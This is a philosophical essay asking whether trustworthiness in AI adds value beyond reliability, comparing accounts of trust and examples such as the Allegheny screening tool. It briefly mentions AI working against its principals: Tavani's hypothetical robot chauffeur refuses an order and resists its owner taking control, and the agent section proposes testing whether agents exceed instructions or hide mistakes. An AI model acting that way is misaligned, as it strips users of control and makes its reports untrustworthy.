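# Does trustworthiness in AI matter beyond reliability and performance?

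## What "reliable", "trustworthy" and "valuable" mean in this debate

Governments, companies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that deserves the trust of the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. The European Commission set out general principles for it in 2019, and an expert group convened by the Commission drew up an assessment list with seven requirements, including technical robustness, transparency and accountability. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) complain that such lists give no reason for including one item and not another. They also complain that AI research rarely mentions the distinction between being trustworthy and being merely reliable, which philosophers have written about at length. The distinction matters in practice to anyone who builds, buys or regulates AI,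 because it affects whether they have any reason to want a system that already works to be trustworthy too.

Suppose two programs read medical scans for signs of cancer. Each has read the same 1,000 scans and got 960 right, and they cost the same and run at the same speed. A hospital that looks only at performance, meaning how well a system does on a given task or test, has no reason to prefer either. People disagree about whether one program could still be better because it is trustworthy and the other is not. Some say a hospital wants only correct answers from such a program, so "trustworthy" is at best a flattering word for "accurate". Others think the trustworthy program would be better, but disagree about what it would have that the other lacks. Much of the dispute comes from writers using the same words in different senses.

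### Relying on something and trusting someone

To rely on a thing is to act on the expectation that it will do something, whatever the reason it does it. The philosopher Richard Holton adds that a person who relies on an event needs only to plan around its happening, and need not be sure that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows him on this point. People rely in this way on alarm clocks, chairs, the weather and one another.

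Trust seems to be narrower than reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes the two by which reaction fits a failure, since someone can betray our trust but can only disappoint our reliance. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. A friend who gives away a secret does betray the person who confided in her. Baier also observes that reliance often outlives trust. After a poisoning scare, shoppers who no longer trust the strangers around them may keep buying food from the same shelves because they count on the new security guards to deter anyone with bad intentions.

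Katherine Hawley summarised the common view of trust as reliance "plus some extra factor". Durán and Pozzi (2025) use the same formula to organise the debate about machines in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature. They point out that a car that will not start on a cold morning has not betrayed its owner, and that it would be odd to demand an apology from it. In their view, "trusting" a car is a figure of speech for relying on it.

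Baier's test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting her to misuse it, because they hope the gesture will make her more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If she does misuse the car, her parents will probably feel more disappointed than betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as unusual, which seems fair. Feeling betrayed when let down is a good sign of ordinary trust, though perhaps not part of its definition.

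Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is the other party's property of deserving trust. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, although she was not trustworthy. Conversely, prejudice about a speaker's race, gender or class can lead people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it.

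Trust also has a scope. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a person trusts her neighbour to water the plants during a holiday but would not trust him to look after her daughter. This kind of trust involves someone who trusts, someone she trusts, and a task. People also speak of trusting a person with no task in mind. Most philosophers take trust to do a task as basic and explain general trust in terms of it. Hawley, for instance, analysed trust in a person as reliance on her to meet whatever commitments she may have. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother before it can think about tasks, which suggests that general trust comes first. This dispute matters less for the scan reader, since a hospital would trust it only to find tumours. It may matter more for a general-purpose assistant that the same person consults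 about her tax return and her marriage.

### Four accounts of the extra factor

If trust is reliance plus something, then a trustworthy party must be reliable plus something, and the accounts differ over what.

Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness through self-interest. On his "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person takes the interests of the one who trusts her into her own because she wants to keep up their relationship. The account suits business partners well and doesn't require guessing at anyone's feelings. Its weakness appears when the relationship stops being useful. Karen Jones's *From Trust to Trustworthiness* uses one of Hardin's own examples against him, the merchant Trifonov in *The Brothers Karamazov*. Trifonov and an army officer make money together from army funds for as long as the officer holds his post. When the posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he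 has borrowed and denies there was ever an arrangement. He had never cared about the officer's interests, but had acted as if he did because it served his own.

Baier's own answer was that a trustworthy party is reliable out of goodwill. It cares about the person who trusts it, or about what that person has left in its care. This explains betrayal, because someone who counted on another's care and finds there was none has a grievance that Kant's neighbours could not have had. But goodwill seems unnecessary in some cases, since people trust strangers to give them honest directions without supposing that the strangers are fond of them. Relying on someone's goodwill also seems insufficient for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill and we wouldn't say he trusts her.

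Jones at first defended a version of the goodwill account but later gave it up. She came to think that if goodwill means friendly feeling, the account excludes too many trustworthy people, and if goodwill also covers honesty, conscientiousness and the rest, having it means only having some decent motive. In her later account, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, B is trustworthy for A in some domain if B is competent in it and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. B may respond this way out of friendship or professional conscience, but not out of fear, because a frightened person attends to other people's expectations only as a sign of when punishment might come. The drawback of the account is that B has to recognise that A is counting on her, whereas Baier thought that people often trust others who don't know they are being trusted.

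Hawley left motives out of her account. On her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it. A person is trustworthy in some respect if he behaves in line with his commitments, for whatever reason. For example, someone who lives off the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch relies on him without trusting him, because the colleague has never undertaken to feed anybody. If the two make a habit of eating together and discuss the next day's menu, a commitment may develop between them, and betrayal then becomes possible. Hawley counts implicit and even unwelcome commitments, and critics doubt that commitment in this wide sense always matches trust. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship sank, who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first.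 The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers did what they were committed to doing and saved the officers first, and the sailor felt betrayed.

None of the four accounts is generally accepted, and the choice among them matters a great deal for the two scan readers. A program can hardly feel goodwill towards a patient, but it is less absurd to say that it comes with commitments, even if they are only the ones its makers took on when they designed it to find tumours.

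### The employer who fears the law

An example from Nancy Nyquist Potter has persuaded many philosophers that trustworthiness requires more than reliability, and the 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses it to make this point. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he believes he would face legal sanctions otherwise. The women can plan around his conduct, but many people would refuse to call him trustworthy. Baier's test supports the same conclusion, because if the women know why he treats them well, he can disappoint them by lapsing but cannot betray them.

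The example does not persuade everyone. Margaret Urban Walker lists fear of penalties among the motives a trustworthy person may have, as long as he acts as he should. Hawley's account leads to a similar verdict, because an employer is presumably committed to treating staff decently, this man does so, and his reasons do not count against him.

The employer example may not separate trustworthiness from reliability, and this difficulty matters a good deal for machines. The employer behaves well only while the law stands and he expects someone to enforce it. A person who denies that he is trustworthy may be thinking of what he would do if the law were repealed, and that is a fact about his reliability. Reliability has two senses here. Tested reliability is how consistently a person or system succeeds in the cases someone has observed. Counterfactual reliability is how consistently it would succeed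 across all the relevant circumstances it could meet, observed or not. The employer has a spotless tested record but poor counterfactual reliability, at least if a change in the law counts as a relevant circumstance. Jones's argument against fear has the same structure, since she says the frightened person stops responding once the prospect of retaliation is gone. Both arguments may therefore show only that good conduct in the past is not enough, which a defender of plain reliability can accept.

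Joshua Kelsall closes this gap with two cases in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* (2022). Count Dracula's servant Renfield obeys him out of fear and a desire for immortality, and Kelsall stipulates that nothing could defeat these motives. Dr Van Helsing stands by his friends out of real attachment, but in some very unlikely situation he could be talked into abandoning them. If being trustworthy were just being reliable, Renfield would be the more trustworthy of the two, and that seems wrong. Because of the stipulation, nobody can explain away this reaction by imagining circumstances in which Renfield would fail.

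Kelsall thinks that people trust others in some capacity, for example as a friend or a colleague, and that the relationship determines whether any particular motive is required. He does not conclude that a good motive is part of trustworthiness in general. Friendship requires one, but it is not obvious that a radiologist's relationship with her software does.

Cases like these are fairly good evidence that "trustworthy" and "reliable" differ in meaning, at least when people apply the words to one another. They are much weaker evidence that the difference has any value, since someone could refuse to call Renfield trustworthy and still prefer him as a night watchman.

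### Kinds of value

Calling trustworthiness valuable can mean several things. Something has instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else, as an umbrella is for keeping people dry. It has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as pleasure, knowledge and friendship are often thought to be. Many authors call final value "intrinsic value", which is harmless for most purposes. Strictly, though, intrinsic value depends only on the properties a thing has apart from its relations to anything else.

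Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983, reprinted 1996) that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. The distinction between final and instrumental goods concerns whether people value a thing as an end or as a means. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goods concerns where the thing gets its goodness. If the two distinctions are separate, a thing could be good as an end even though its goodness comes from something outside it, such as somebody's interest in it.

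Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept that final value need not be intrinsic, but they think Korsgaard's argument for this conclusion is faulty. "Where a thing gets its goodness" could refer to the features that make the thing good or to whatever makes those features count. They compare this to chess, where the legality of a move depends on the move itself and the position on the board, but such moves are legal at all only because of human convention. Similarly, human desires might give an object its value even if the object has that value purely because of its internal features. Its value would then still be intrinsic in the strict sense.

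Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen support the conclusion with their own examples of things that people value for their relation to someone or something else. An original painting may be valuable for its own sake because the artist painted it, which is not true of even a perfect copy. A wilderness may be valuable because humans have never touched it, and a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana. Someone could object that the dress is only a means for admirers to feel connected to her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may well explain how people came to value the dress, but it does not follow that they value it as a tool for some purpose.

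This matters for trustworthiness because, on most of the accounts above, it is a relation: B is trustworthy for A, with respect to some task, given what A is counting on or what B has undertaken. If those accounts are right, a system that is valuable for its own sake because it is trustworthy has final value that is not intrinsic in the strict sense. Showing that software has no inner life, and so no internal property of the right sort, would not be enough to rule out such value. But the painting and the dress show only that value of this form is possible, so a separate argument is needed to show that any system has it.

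Trustworthiness could have instrumental value in two ways. It might make a system succeed more often, in which case it is useful only because reliability is. Or it might be useful in another way, for example by ensuring that someone owes an injured patient an answer when the program fails. Only the second kind of usefulness would be a benefit beyond reliability, and a person could believe in it while denying that trustworthiness has any value for its own sake.

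### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Writers on trustworthy AI often move among three questions as though an answer to one settled the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI can be trustworthy at all. In an early paper, Jones held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, which she said may be "natural or artificial" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A number of philosophers hold that present AI systems are not agents of the required kind. Simion and Kelp object that people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and get either answer, without supposing that the car has a good character. They conclude that accounts based on goodwill or virtue are modelled too closely on human beings. They propose instead that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, which an artefact can have through its function.

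Whether trusting AI is good is a different question, which concerns the attitude of the people who use a system. Alemi's patients show that trust can do harm when the other party does not deserve it, and Baier warned that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust just as justice and fellowship do. Trust can also be worth extending to a party that is not yet trustworthy, as the parents of the teenage driver hope. A survey finding that the public trusts AI more than before is therefore not evidence that AI has become more trustworthy, or that the increase in trust is good.

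The remaining question is whether it is good for AI to be trustworthy. This question concerns a property of the system, or perhaps of the system together with the people responsible for it, and it would arise even if no user ever trusted the system. Someone who thinks that no present program could be trustworthy can still ask whether being trustworthy would make a program better, and so whether developers should try to build one that is.

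The debate is about this last question, which the two scan readers help to state more exactly. Their equal scores on 1,000 scans show only that they were equally reliable in the test. If the trustworthy program would also cope better with a new type of scanner, or with patients unlike those in the test, its greater counterfactual reliability is enough to explain why it is the better program. So the comparison has to hold counterfactual reliability equal too, along with price, speed and anything else a buyer might care about. The programs then differ only in whether they have the extra factor that a given account of trustworthiness requires. Anyone who thinks trustworthiness is just reliability will say that no such pair could exist, which settles the question for them. For everyone else, the question is whether trustworthiness adds anything of value when reliability is held fixed, where value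 includes both final value and any usefulness that does not come from succeeding more often.

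## The view that reliability is enough

The simplest view is that people should want AI to be reliable and need nothing more from the machine itself. Those who hold it often start from a narrower claim, that trust between people has features no machine shares. Ryan (2020) defends that claim in detail in *In AI We Trust*, responding to the European Commission's expert group, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations that build and use it.

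### Trust without motives or blame

Ryan lists what is involved when A trusts B to do something. A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, and is vulnerable to what B does. A also has some view of B's reasons for acting, and may feel betrayed if B fails. AI can meet the first three conditions. Passengers can feel confident in a self-driving car, the car can drive well, and the passengers are vulnerable to what it does. Ryan thinks any failure to meet these conditions is an engineering problem that may pass, as it did when chess programs improved.

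Ryan argues that AI cannot meet the conditions on trust that involve motive and betrayal. The goodwill account, which he calls "affective", requires B to be moved by the fact that A is counting on it. Programmers can make a system display concern, but he thinks nothing matters to a system that feels nothing, so it cannot care about anyone. On what he calls the normative account, A expects B to do what it ought to do, so B must be something A could fairly blame for failing. Ryan denies that AI can be fairly blamed. If a software fault makes a car crash, he says, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by citing the car's autonomy. On the third account, the rational one, A predicts from B's record that B will act as expected, whatever its motive. AI meets this condition, but so does Potter's sexist employer, whom his staff can rely on without trusting. Ryan concludes that the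 rational account describes reliance, not trust.

One of his examples comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines ordering a robot chauffeur to drive through a red light because his wife needs to reach a hospital. The robot refuses, and resists when he tries to take control of the car. Tavani says he would feel let down but accepts that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative.

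If Ryan is right, people can rely on AI but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. He adds that only something that can be trusted can be trustworthy, so AI cannot be trustworthy either. His argument depends on his list of accounts of trust being complete, but the list leaves out Simion and Kelp's view, which requires neither feelings nor blame. Ryan also doesn't show that reliability is enough. He shows at most that machines lack what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability, and that could still be worth having. Someone could accept his whole argument and still regret the conclusion, as one might regret that a nursing robot cannot be fond of its patients. Ryan himself still wants the organisations that use AI to be trustworthy.

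Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, comes closer to the question of value by asking what trust is for. His answer, taken from Karen Jones, is that people need one another's help but can't be sure of getting it. Letting someone know that you are counting on them gives them an extra reason to help, so trust reduces the risk that makes it necessary. Trusting a car does not make it more reliable. Al writes in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that YouTube will not recommend better videos because a viewer trusts it, and that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not change the next route. He accepts that people can trust dogs and institutions, because these can respond to trust. But he says that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect.

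This supports the defender of reliability in a way that Ryan's argument does not. If the point of trusting is to get a response, and the machine does not respond, then nobody gains by trusting it instead of relying on it. Even the hospital example helps the defender, since Al does not say what the patients would lose.

The comparison with cars is weaker for chat assistants, because their output depends on whatever the user types. If a user mentions that a child's safety depends on the answer, the output could well change. It is hard to say whether such a change amounts to treating the user's dependence as a reason. Al avoids this question by restricting his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks.

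### The child-welfare screener

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that even if a machine had a real moral sense, this would not reduce the risk to the people who depend on it. By reliability they mean consistent competence, which is the same as counterfactual reliability, so they can't be accused of mistaking a lucky record for reliability.

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania has used since 2016 to assess reports of possible child abuse or neglect. The tool combines hundreds of items of data into a score out of 20. Above a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a human screener decides, with the score as one consideration among others. Screeners have information that the tool lacks, for instance that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other, while the tool's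 score tends to rise with each new report. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed people working with the tool and heard that the score could also seem to change at random when someone ran it again with no obvious change in the inputs. Dorsch and Deroy count this as a clear case of unreliability.

A wrong score can send investigators to a safe home or leave a child in a dangerous one. The screener therefore needs calibrated reliance, which means following the score when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy say that if she did this perfectly, the vulnerability the tool creates would disappear. They judge any proposed improvement by whether it helps her tell right scores from wrong ones.

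They then ask what would make the tool trustworthy. Their answer is that it would have to do the right thing for the right reasons, which they call moral rationality. Adjusting its predictions after mistakes would only make it more reliable. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they say moral rationality requires either the ability to think of a norm as a norm or emotions that motivate one to follow it. They think present AI has neither, but they suppose otherwise for the sake of argument.

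If the county replaced the tool with a person of perfect moral character who read the same files and reported a number, the screener would still have to work out whether the number was right. A person can be good without knowing how much weight to give a parent's old conviction, and someone with no morals might be very good at judging it. Emotions would be no more useful. If the tool reported that fear rather than sadness had led it to score a case 15 out of 20, the screener would have to find out what the fear was about. An explanation of the score could help her, and a tool can list the facts that most affected its result without having any moral capacities.

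This is the best argument for the view, and it largely succeeds for a tool with one narrow job. Its weakness is the assumption that the morally perfect replacement would only provide a number. A conscientious colleague would also say when she was guessing, and would mention that the last four calls all came from the mother's former husband. Habits like these help the screener, but Dorsch and Deroy can reply that engineers could build each of them into a machine with no conscience. That reply is plausible as long as someone can list the useful habits in advance.

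The argument is also made mainly from the screener's point of view. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Pulitzer Center, found that families and their lawyers could never be sure what part the score had played, because they were not allowed to know what it was. Better calibration would mean fewer mistaken investigations, but a family facing one would be no better able to challenge it.

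### The untrained partner with the scissors

Dorsch and Deroy do think that trustworthiness is useful among people. Suppose you ask your partner, who has never cut anyone's hair, to cut yours. You have no reason to think he is reliable at it, but you ask him because you know he is considerate and will be careful with the scissors. On this view, people rely on trustworthiness when they do not know how well someone will do a task. This works fairly often because good people tend to take care.

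Developers train a machine-learning tool on cases with known answers, and they can use such cases to test how well it performs. Once they have this evidence of its skill, nobody needs to rely on good character instead.

Dorsch and Deroy propose a rule about language, which they call the Principle of the Non-equivalence of Trustworthiness and Reliability. Under this rule, writers should use "trustworthy" only where it means something more than "reliable". If a writer on science or policy could substitute "reliable" without losing any meaning, she should do so, because "trustworthy" encourages readers to make moral judgements about a machine. The rule is sensible, and people on every side of the debate could adopt it, since those who think trustworthiness does add something can follow it and still use the word.

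### One number for the model, another for the case

Instead of moral capacities, Dorsch and Deroy recommend that the tool show the screener a second number for how reliable its score is. The screener could then distinguish a score of 18 given with 80% confidence from the same score given with 20% confidence. Dorsch and Deroy also recommend explanations, including counterfactual ones. For example, the tool might show that its confidence would fall from 90% to 20% if a parent had no recent drug charges. They cite experiments in which confidence scores helped people decide when to rely on a system.

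They offer the F1 score as an example of a reliability score, but mistakenly describe it as a measure of the system's confidence in a classification. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of flagged cases that the tool was right to flag, and recall is the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag.

Suppose developers test a tool on 1,000 past calls, 100 of which ended with a court removing the child. The tool flags 120 calls, including 80 of those 100. Its precision is 80/120, or about 0.67, its recall is 80/100, or 0.8, and its F1 score is about 0.73. The F1 score describes the tool's performance on the whole set of calls, so it stays the same whether the tool's confidence about today's call is close to 100% or close to 50%. The county can use it to choose between two tools, and the screener can use it to judge roughly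 how far to rely on this one in general, but she cannot use it to work out which of today's scores to doubt.

Dorsch and Deroy also mention that some methods give a probability for each case, including logistic regression, which they say the Allegheny tool uses. This is the right kind of number if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 in 100 of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. But the tool's existing score already reflects an estimated probability, so the screener would learn nothing new from seeing it repeated as a second number. A useful second number would have to measure something else, such as how many similar families appeared in the training data.

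Their argument about moral capacities still holds, since it never depended on the F1 score, but their optimism about how little remains to be done is less justified. They say that many machine-learning systems already meet the demand for reliability, partly because such scores are so easy to obtain. The screener has to decide individual cases, and a trustworthy measure of confidence in an individual case is harder to get than an F1 score.

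### Reliable at what?

Even the "known right answer" in the Allegheny example is an imperfect measure of whether a child is in danger. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, so it learns from what courts did. Some children suffer harm that no court hears about, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home. The tool could therefore predict removals perfectly and still mislead a screener who wants to know whether a child is in danger. Someone decided that removal was a good enough stand-in for danger, and no measure of how reliably the tool predicts removal can show that the decision was right.

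Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. An analysis of errors suggested that the welfare of both groups improved. So a tool with an imperfect target and no moral sense can apparently do good, which supports the view that reliability is enough.

Computational reliabilism is a fuller account of how people establish that a system is reliable. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek first applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán extended it to algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025). On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable, even if no one can see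 how it works inside.

Durán, too, means more by reliability than a good record. He treats it as a propensity, which nobody can observe directly, so people have to look for signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as validation against clinical data and tests on unfamiliar inputs. Others concern the science behind the program, such as whether its categories make sense and whether the right experts helped build it. Wider scrutiny through replication, debate and independent testing provides further evidence. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients.

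Durán argues that an accurate system can still be unreliable. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not come just from memorising noise. Durán nevertheless calls the network unreliable because "criminal" is a legal and social category, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it with the distance between a person's eyes.

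Durán and Pozzi, however, say the same network's accuracy may qualify it as reliable, but that nobody should trust its outputs, because sentencing people by their features would be unjust. "Reliable" means different things in the two verdicts. Reliability is plainly not enough if it means only accuracy on the test. The view is much stronger if reliability also includes sound concepts and expert scrutiny, and many items on the usual lists of requirements for trustworthy AI then become evidence of reliability. But the word then covers judgements about good science that can't be made by counting successes.

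The theory has its own difficulties. Durán and Pozzi point out that a system can be reliable overall and still miss one patient's cancer, and it is unclear whether her doctor is entitled to keep relying on it. In practice, people may also have only a few indicators of reliability and give them too much weight. A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of people and AI, such as the screener and her tool. It treats complementarity, roughly a team's ability to do better than either member alone, as one more sign of reliability.

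### Redefining trustworthiness as reliable competence

Another defence of reliability redefines "trustworthy" so that the term no longer excludes machines. It drops Jones's condition that a trustworthy party must respond to being counted on, and counts A as trustworthy for B if A is reliably competent. The argument is that Jones needed the condition because competent people can choose not to use their competence. Machines make no such choice, so the condition is unnecessary for them. On this view, it is circular to cite the condition as proof that machines cannot be trustworthy.

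On this view, competence in a machine means accuracy under the usual conditions, and reliability means robustness, or accuracy that holds up when conditions change. ALVINN, an early self-driving system, had the first without the second. It learned to drive along a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and drove well there. When its developers turned the vehicle around, it swerved from one edge of the road to the other, because it had learned to look for the ditch as well as the road. Privacy and good purposes count as part of competence where the job requires them. A program that transcribes court hearings must not leak what was said, but privacy hardly matters for one that identifies the genre of famous paintings.

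The charge of circularity goes too far, because Jones had reasons for her condition unrelated to machines. It explains why someone who behaves well only out of fear is not trustworthy. The claim that machines cannot withhold their competence is also easier to accept for ALVINN than for a chat assistant, which may be able to answer a question and still decline to. And if "trustworthy" means only "reliably competent", then under Dorsch and Deroy's rule, policy writers should say "reliable" instead. The two positions agree about what people should want from a machine and disagree mainly about terminology, and a new definition of "trustworthy" cannot show that the things it leaves out have no value.

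### Tasks without a known right answer

Dorsch and Deroy restrict their argument to machine-learning systems trained on data with a known right answer. Much of what people ask of general-purpose AI agents in 2026 falls outside that category. Suppose a woman asks an agent to handle her late father's affairs, including closing his accounts, writing to relatives and deciding which papers to keep. No dataset records the right way to do this for her family. She can check whether an account is closed, but the parts of the job she would care about most have no checkable answers.

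Her position resembles that of the person asking for a haircut. She doesn't know how well the agent will do this particular job, so she wants to know whether it tends to be careful, keeps to what she asked for and checks with her before throwing anything away. By Dorsch and Deroy's own account, trustworthiness is useful among people in this kind of situation. Their argument gives no reason to think it would be useless here.

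A defender of reliability can answer that these tendencies are themselves a kind of reliability. Dorsch and Deroy say that the partner is reliable at conforming to moral norms, though not at cutting hair. Testers could likewise give an agent many different jobs and record how often it exceeds its instructions or hides a mistake. The woman could then rely on its general conduct without evidence about this particular task. This is probably the best reply available, but it changes the view, because conforming reliably to norms in tasks that nobody foresaw is close to what Simion and Kelp mean by trustworthiness. The testers would also have to decide what counted as good conduct in each job, and people will sometimes disagree about that.

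Computational reliabilism helps to some extent because it allows evidence other than a score on labelled data. Expert scrutiny of how an agent works and what it has done elsewhere has some value. But Watson for Oncology is a reason for caution about inferring success in one setting from success in another.

Ryan's argument is also about narrow AI. He set general AI aside in 2020, partly because it was still speculative, and described it as a system that can solve an unfamiliar task without human help. Today's agents at least partly fit that description. His reasons apply to them better than Dorsch and Deroy's do, because the ability to do more kinds of work does not by itself give a system feelings or make it a fair target for blame. So people may still be unable to trust an agent in the full human sense, but it is no longer clear that reliability at known tasks is all they should want from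 it.

### Must trust in AI copy trust between people?

Several philosophers reply that the sceptics Ryan and Al set the wrong standard by measuring AI against trust between humans. Trust in machines might be a different relation with its own conditions. Mark Coeckelbergh speaks of "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to people as social beings. Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced and can deceive people about what machines can do. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, rejects both the complete dismissal of trust in AI and the application of "genuine" trust to it. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats the matter as a problem of conceptual engineering, which means asking what purpose a concept should serve and shaping it to fit. One of its tests for any concept of trust is whether it keeps trust distinct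 from reliance.

The proposal of Ferrario and colleagues has a hard time passing that test. They define a simple form of trust as relying on a system without continuing to monitor it. If a doctor checks a program's recommendations for some months, finds them good and stops checking, they say she now trusts it. Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things without monitoring them, so it is unclear what the word "trust" adds. The proposal also gives the program no property beyond reliability, since only the doctor's attitude has changed.

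In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) offer a more ambitious version, in which trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both give the person who trusts some guarantee in a risky situation. The additional requirement may be goodwill or a moral obligation when we trust people, while for AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Because they do not model trust in AI on trust in people, the objection that machines lack motives does not affect their view.

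Zanotti and colleagues use the example of software that detects skin cancer. Such programs have matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. They are also opaque, so when a diagnosis is wrong, it can be impossible to reconstruct how the program reached it and unclear who is responsible. The reliability view, as Dorsch and Deroy state it, can account for the poor results on dark skin, because a program that fails for some of its patients is not consistently competent, even if its average score is high. Opacity and unclear responsibility are better evidence for Zanotti and colleagues, since a program could have both faults and still diagnose nearly everyone correctly.

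It is less clear what their guarantee consists of. They compare relying on AI with climbing an old ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose, which gives the climber some assurance beyond Jessie's record with ladders. On their account, a cancer detector has no such obligation. Its fairness may make certain errors less likely, but that is still an assurance of reliability. An assurance that someone will answer for the remaining errors would have to come from the developer or the hospital.

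## The view that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations

Unlike Zanotti and colleagues, Simion and Kelp think a cancer detector has obligations of its own, because there are things it is supposed to do. They consider it trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to do them.

### From lists to a definition

Simion and Kelp's complaint that official lists do not justify their items matters in practice. A list that correctly sorted every familiar system into trustworthy or untrustworthy might still fit only the typical cases its writers had in mind. People who used it to judge unusual systems could then rely on untrustworthy ones or reject trustworthy ones. Simion and Kelp also find it unclear whether the listed features add up to trustworthiness or only to reliability.

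Their definition starts with being trustworthy to do one particular thing, which philosophers write as φ. A party is maximally trustworthy to φ if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to φ. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, explain that the strength of a disposition rises with a conditional probability:

P(the party does φ | it has an obligation to φ, and conditions are suitable)

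The closer a party comes to being disposed to meet its obligations in all circumstances, the more trustworthy it is. George usually washes the dishes when he ought to, but he may fail when the Eurovision final is on or when he has nearly finished a book. Ann may fail during Eurovision but not because of a book, so she is more trustworthy about the dishes than he is. Whether either of them counts as trustworthy outright depends on a threshold that varies with the context. The threshold would be higher if they washed dishes for a restaurant than if they were teenagers helping at home.

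People also call someone a trustworthy babysitter or physician, a description that covers many tasks. Simion and Kelp say that the context then determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition to do each one must be. A physician's patients may have different tasks in mind from the people who run her hospital. More than one combination of tasks may be good enough, so two physicians with different strengths can both be trustworthy.

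On this account, obligation separates trustworthiness from reliability. A woman who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but she doesn't owe the shop her business, so she is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy in this respect. Where there is an obligation, the two properties are much closer. The probability above covers suitable conditions that have never occurred as well as those that have, so it is a kind of counterfactual reliability at meeting obligations.

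### Where a program gets its obligations

Simion and Kelp derive a program's obligations from its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, so in a non-moral sense it ought to beat at a certain rate. An artefact's design function is what its designers intended it to do, even if it never works. An artefact can also acquire an etiological function from its history. Knives have this kind of function because their cutting has benefited people, which helps explain why knives still exist. A knife therefore ought to work in a way that reliably cuts under normal conditions, whatever its designer intended. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design function when the two conflict, because doing the job reliably comes first for anything that has a function.

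This rule matters most when a design is bad. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most ordinary tumours. This program is a problem for Hawley's account because, if its commitments come from its design, it keeps them all, and would do so even if the design included a line that made it crash whenever it encountered an ordinary tumour. In the case of people, Hawley answers that taking on a role brings further commitments. But a program's further commitments would have to come from a design plan for cancer-diagnosis programs in general, and Simion and Kelp point out that only particular products have design plans.

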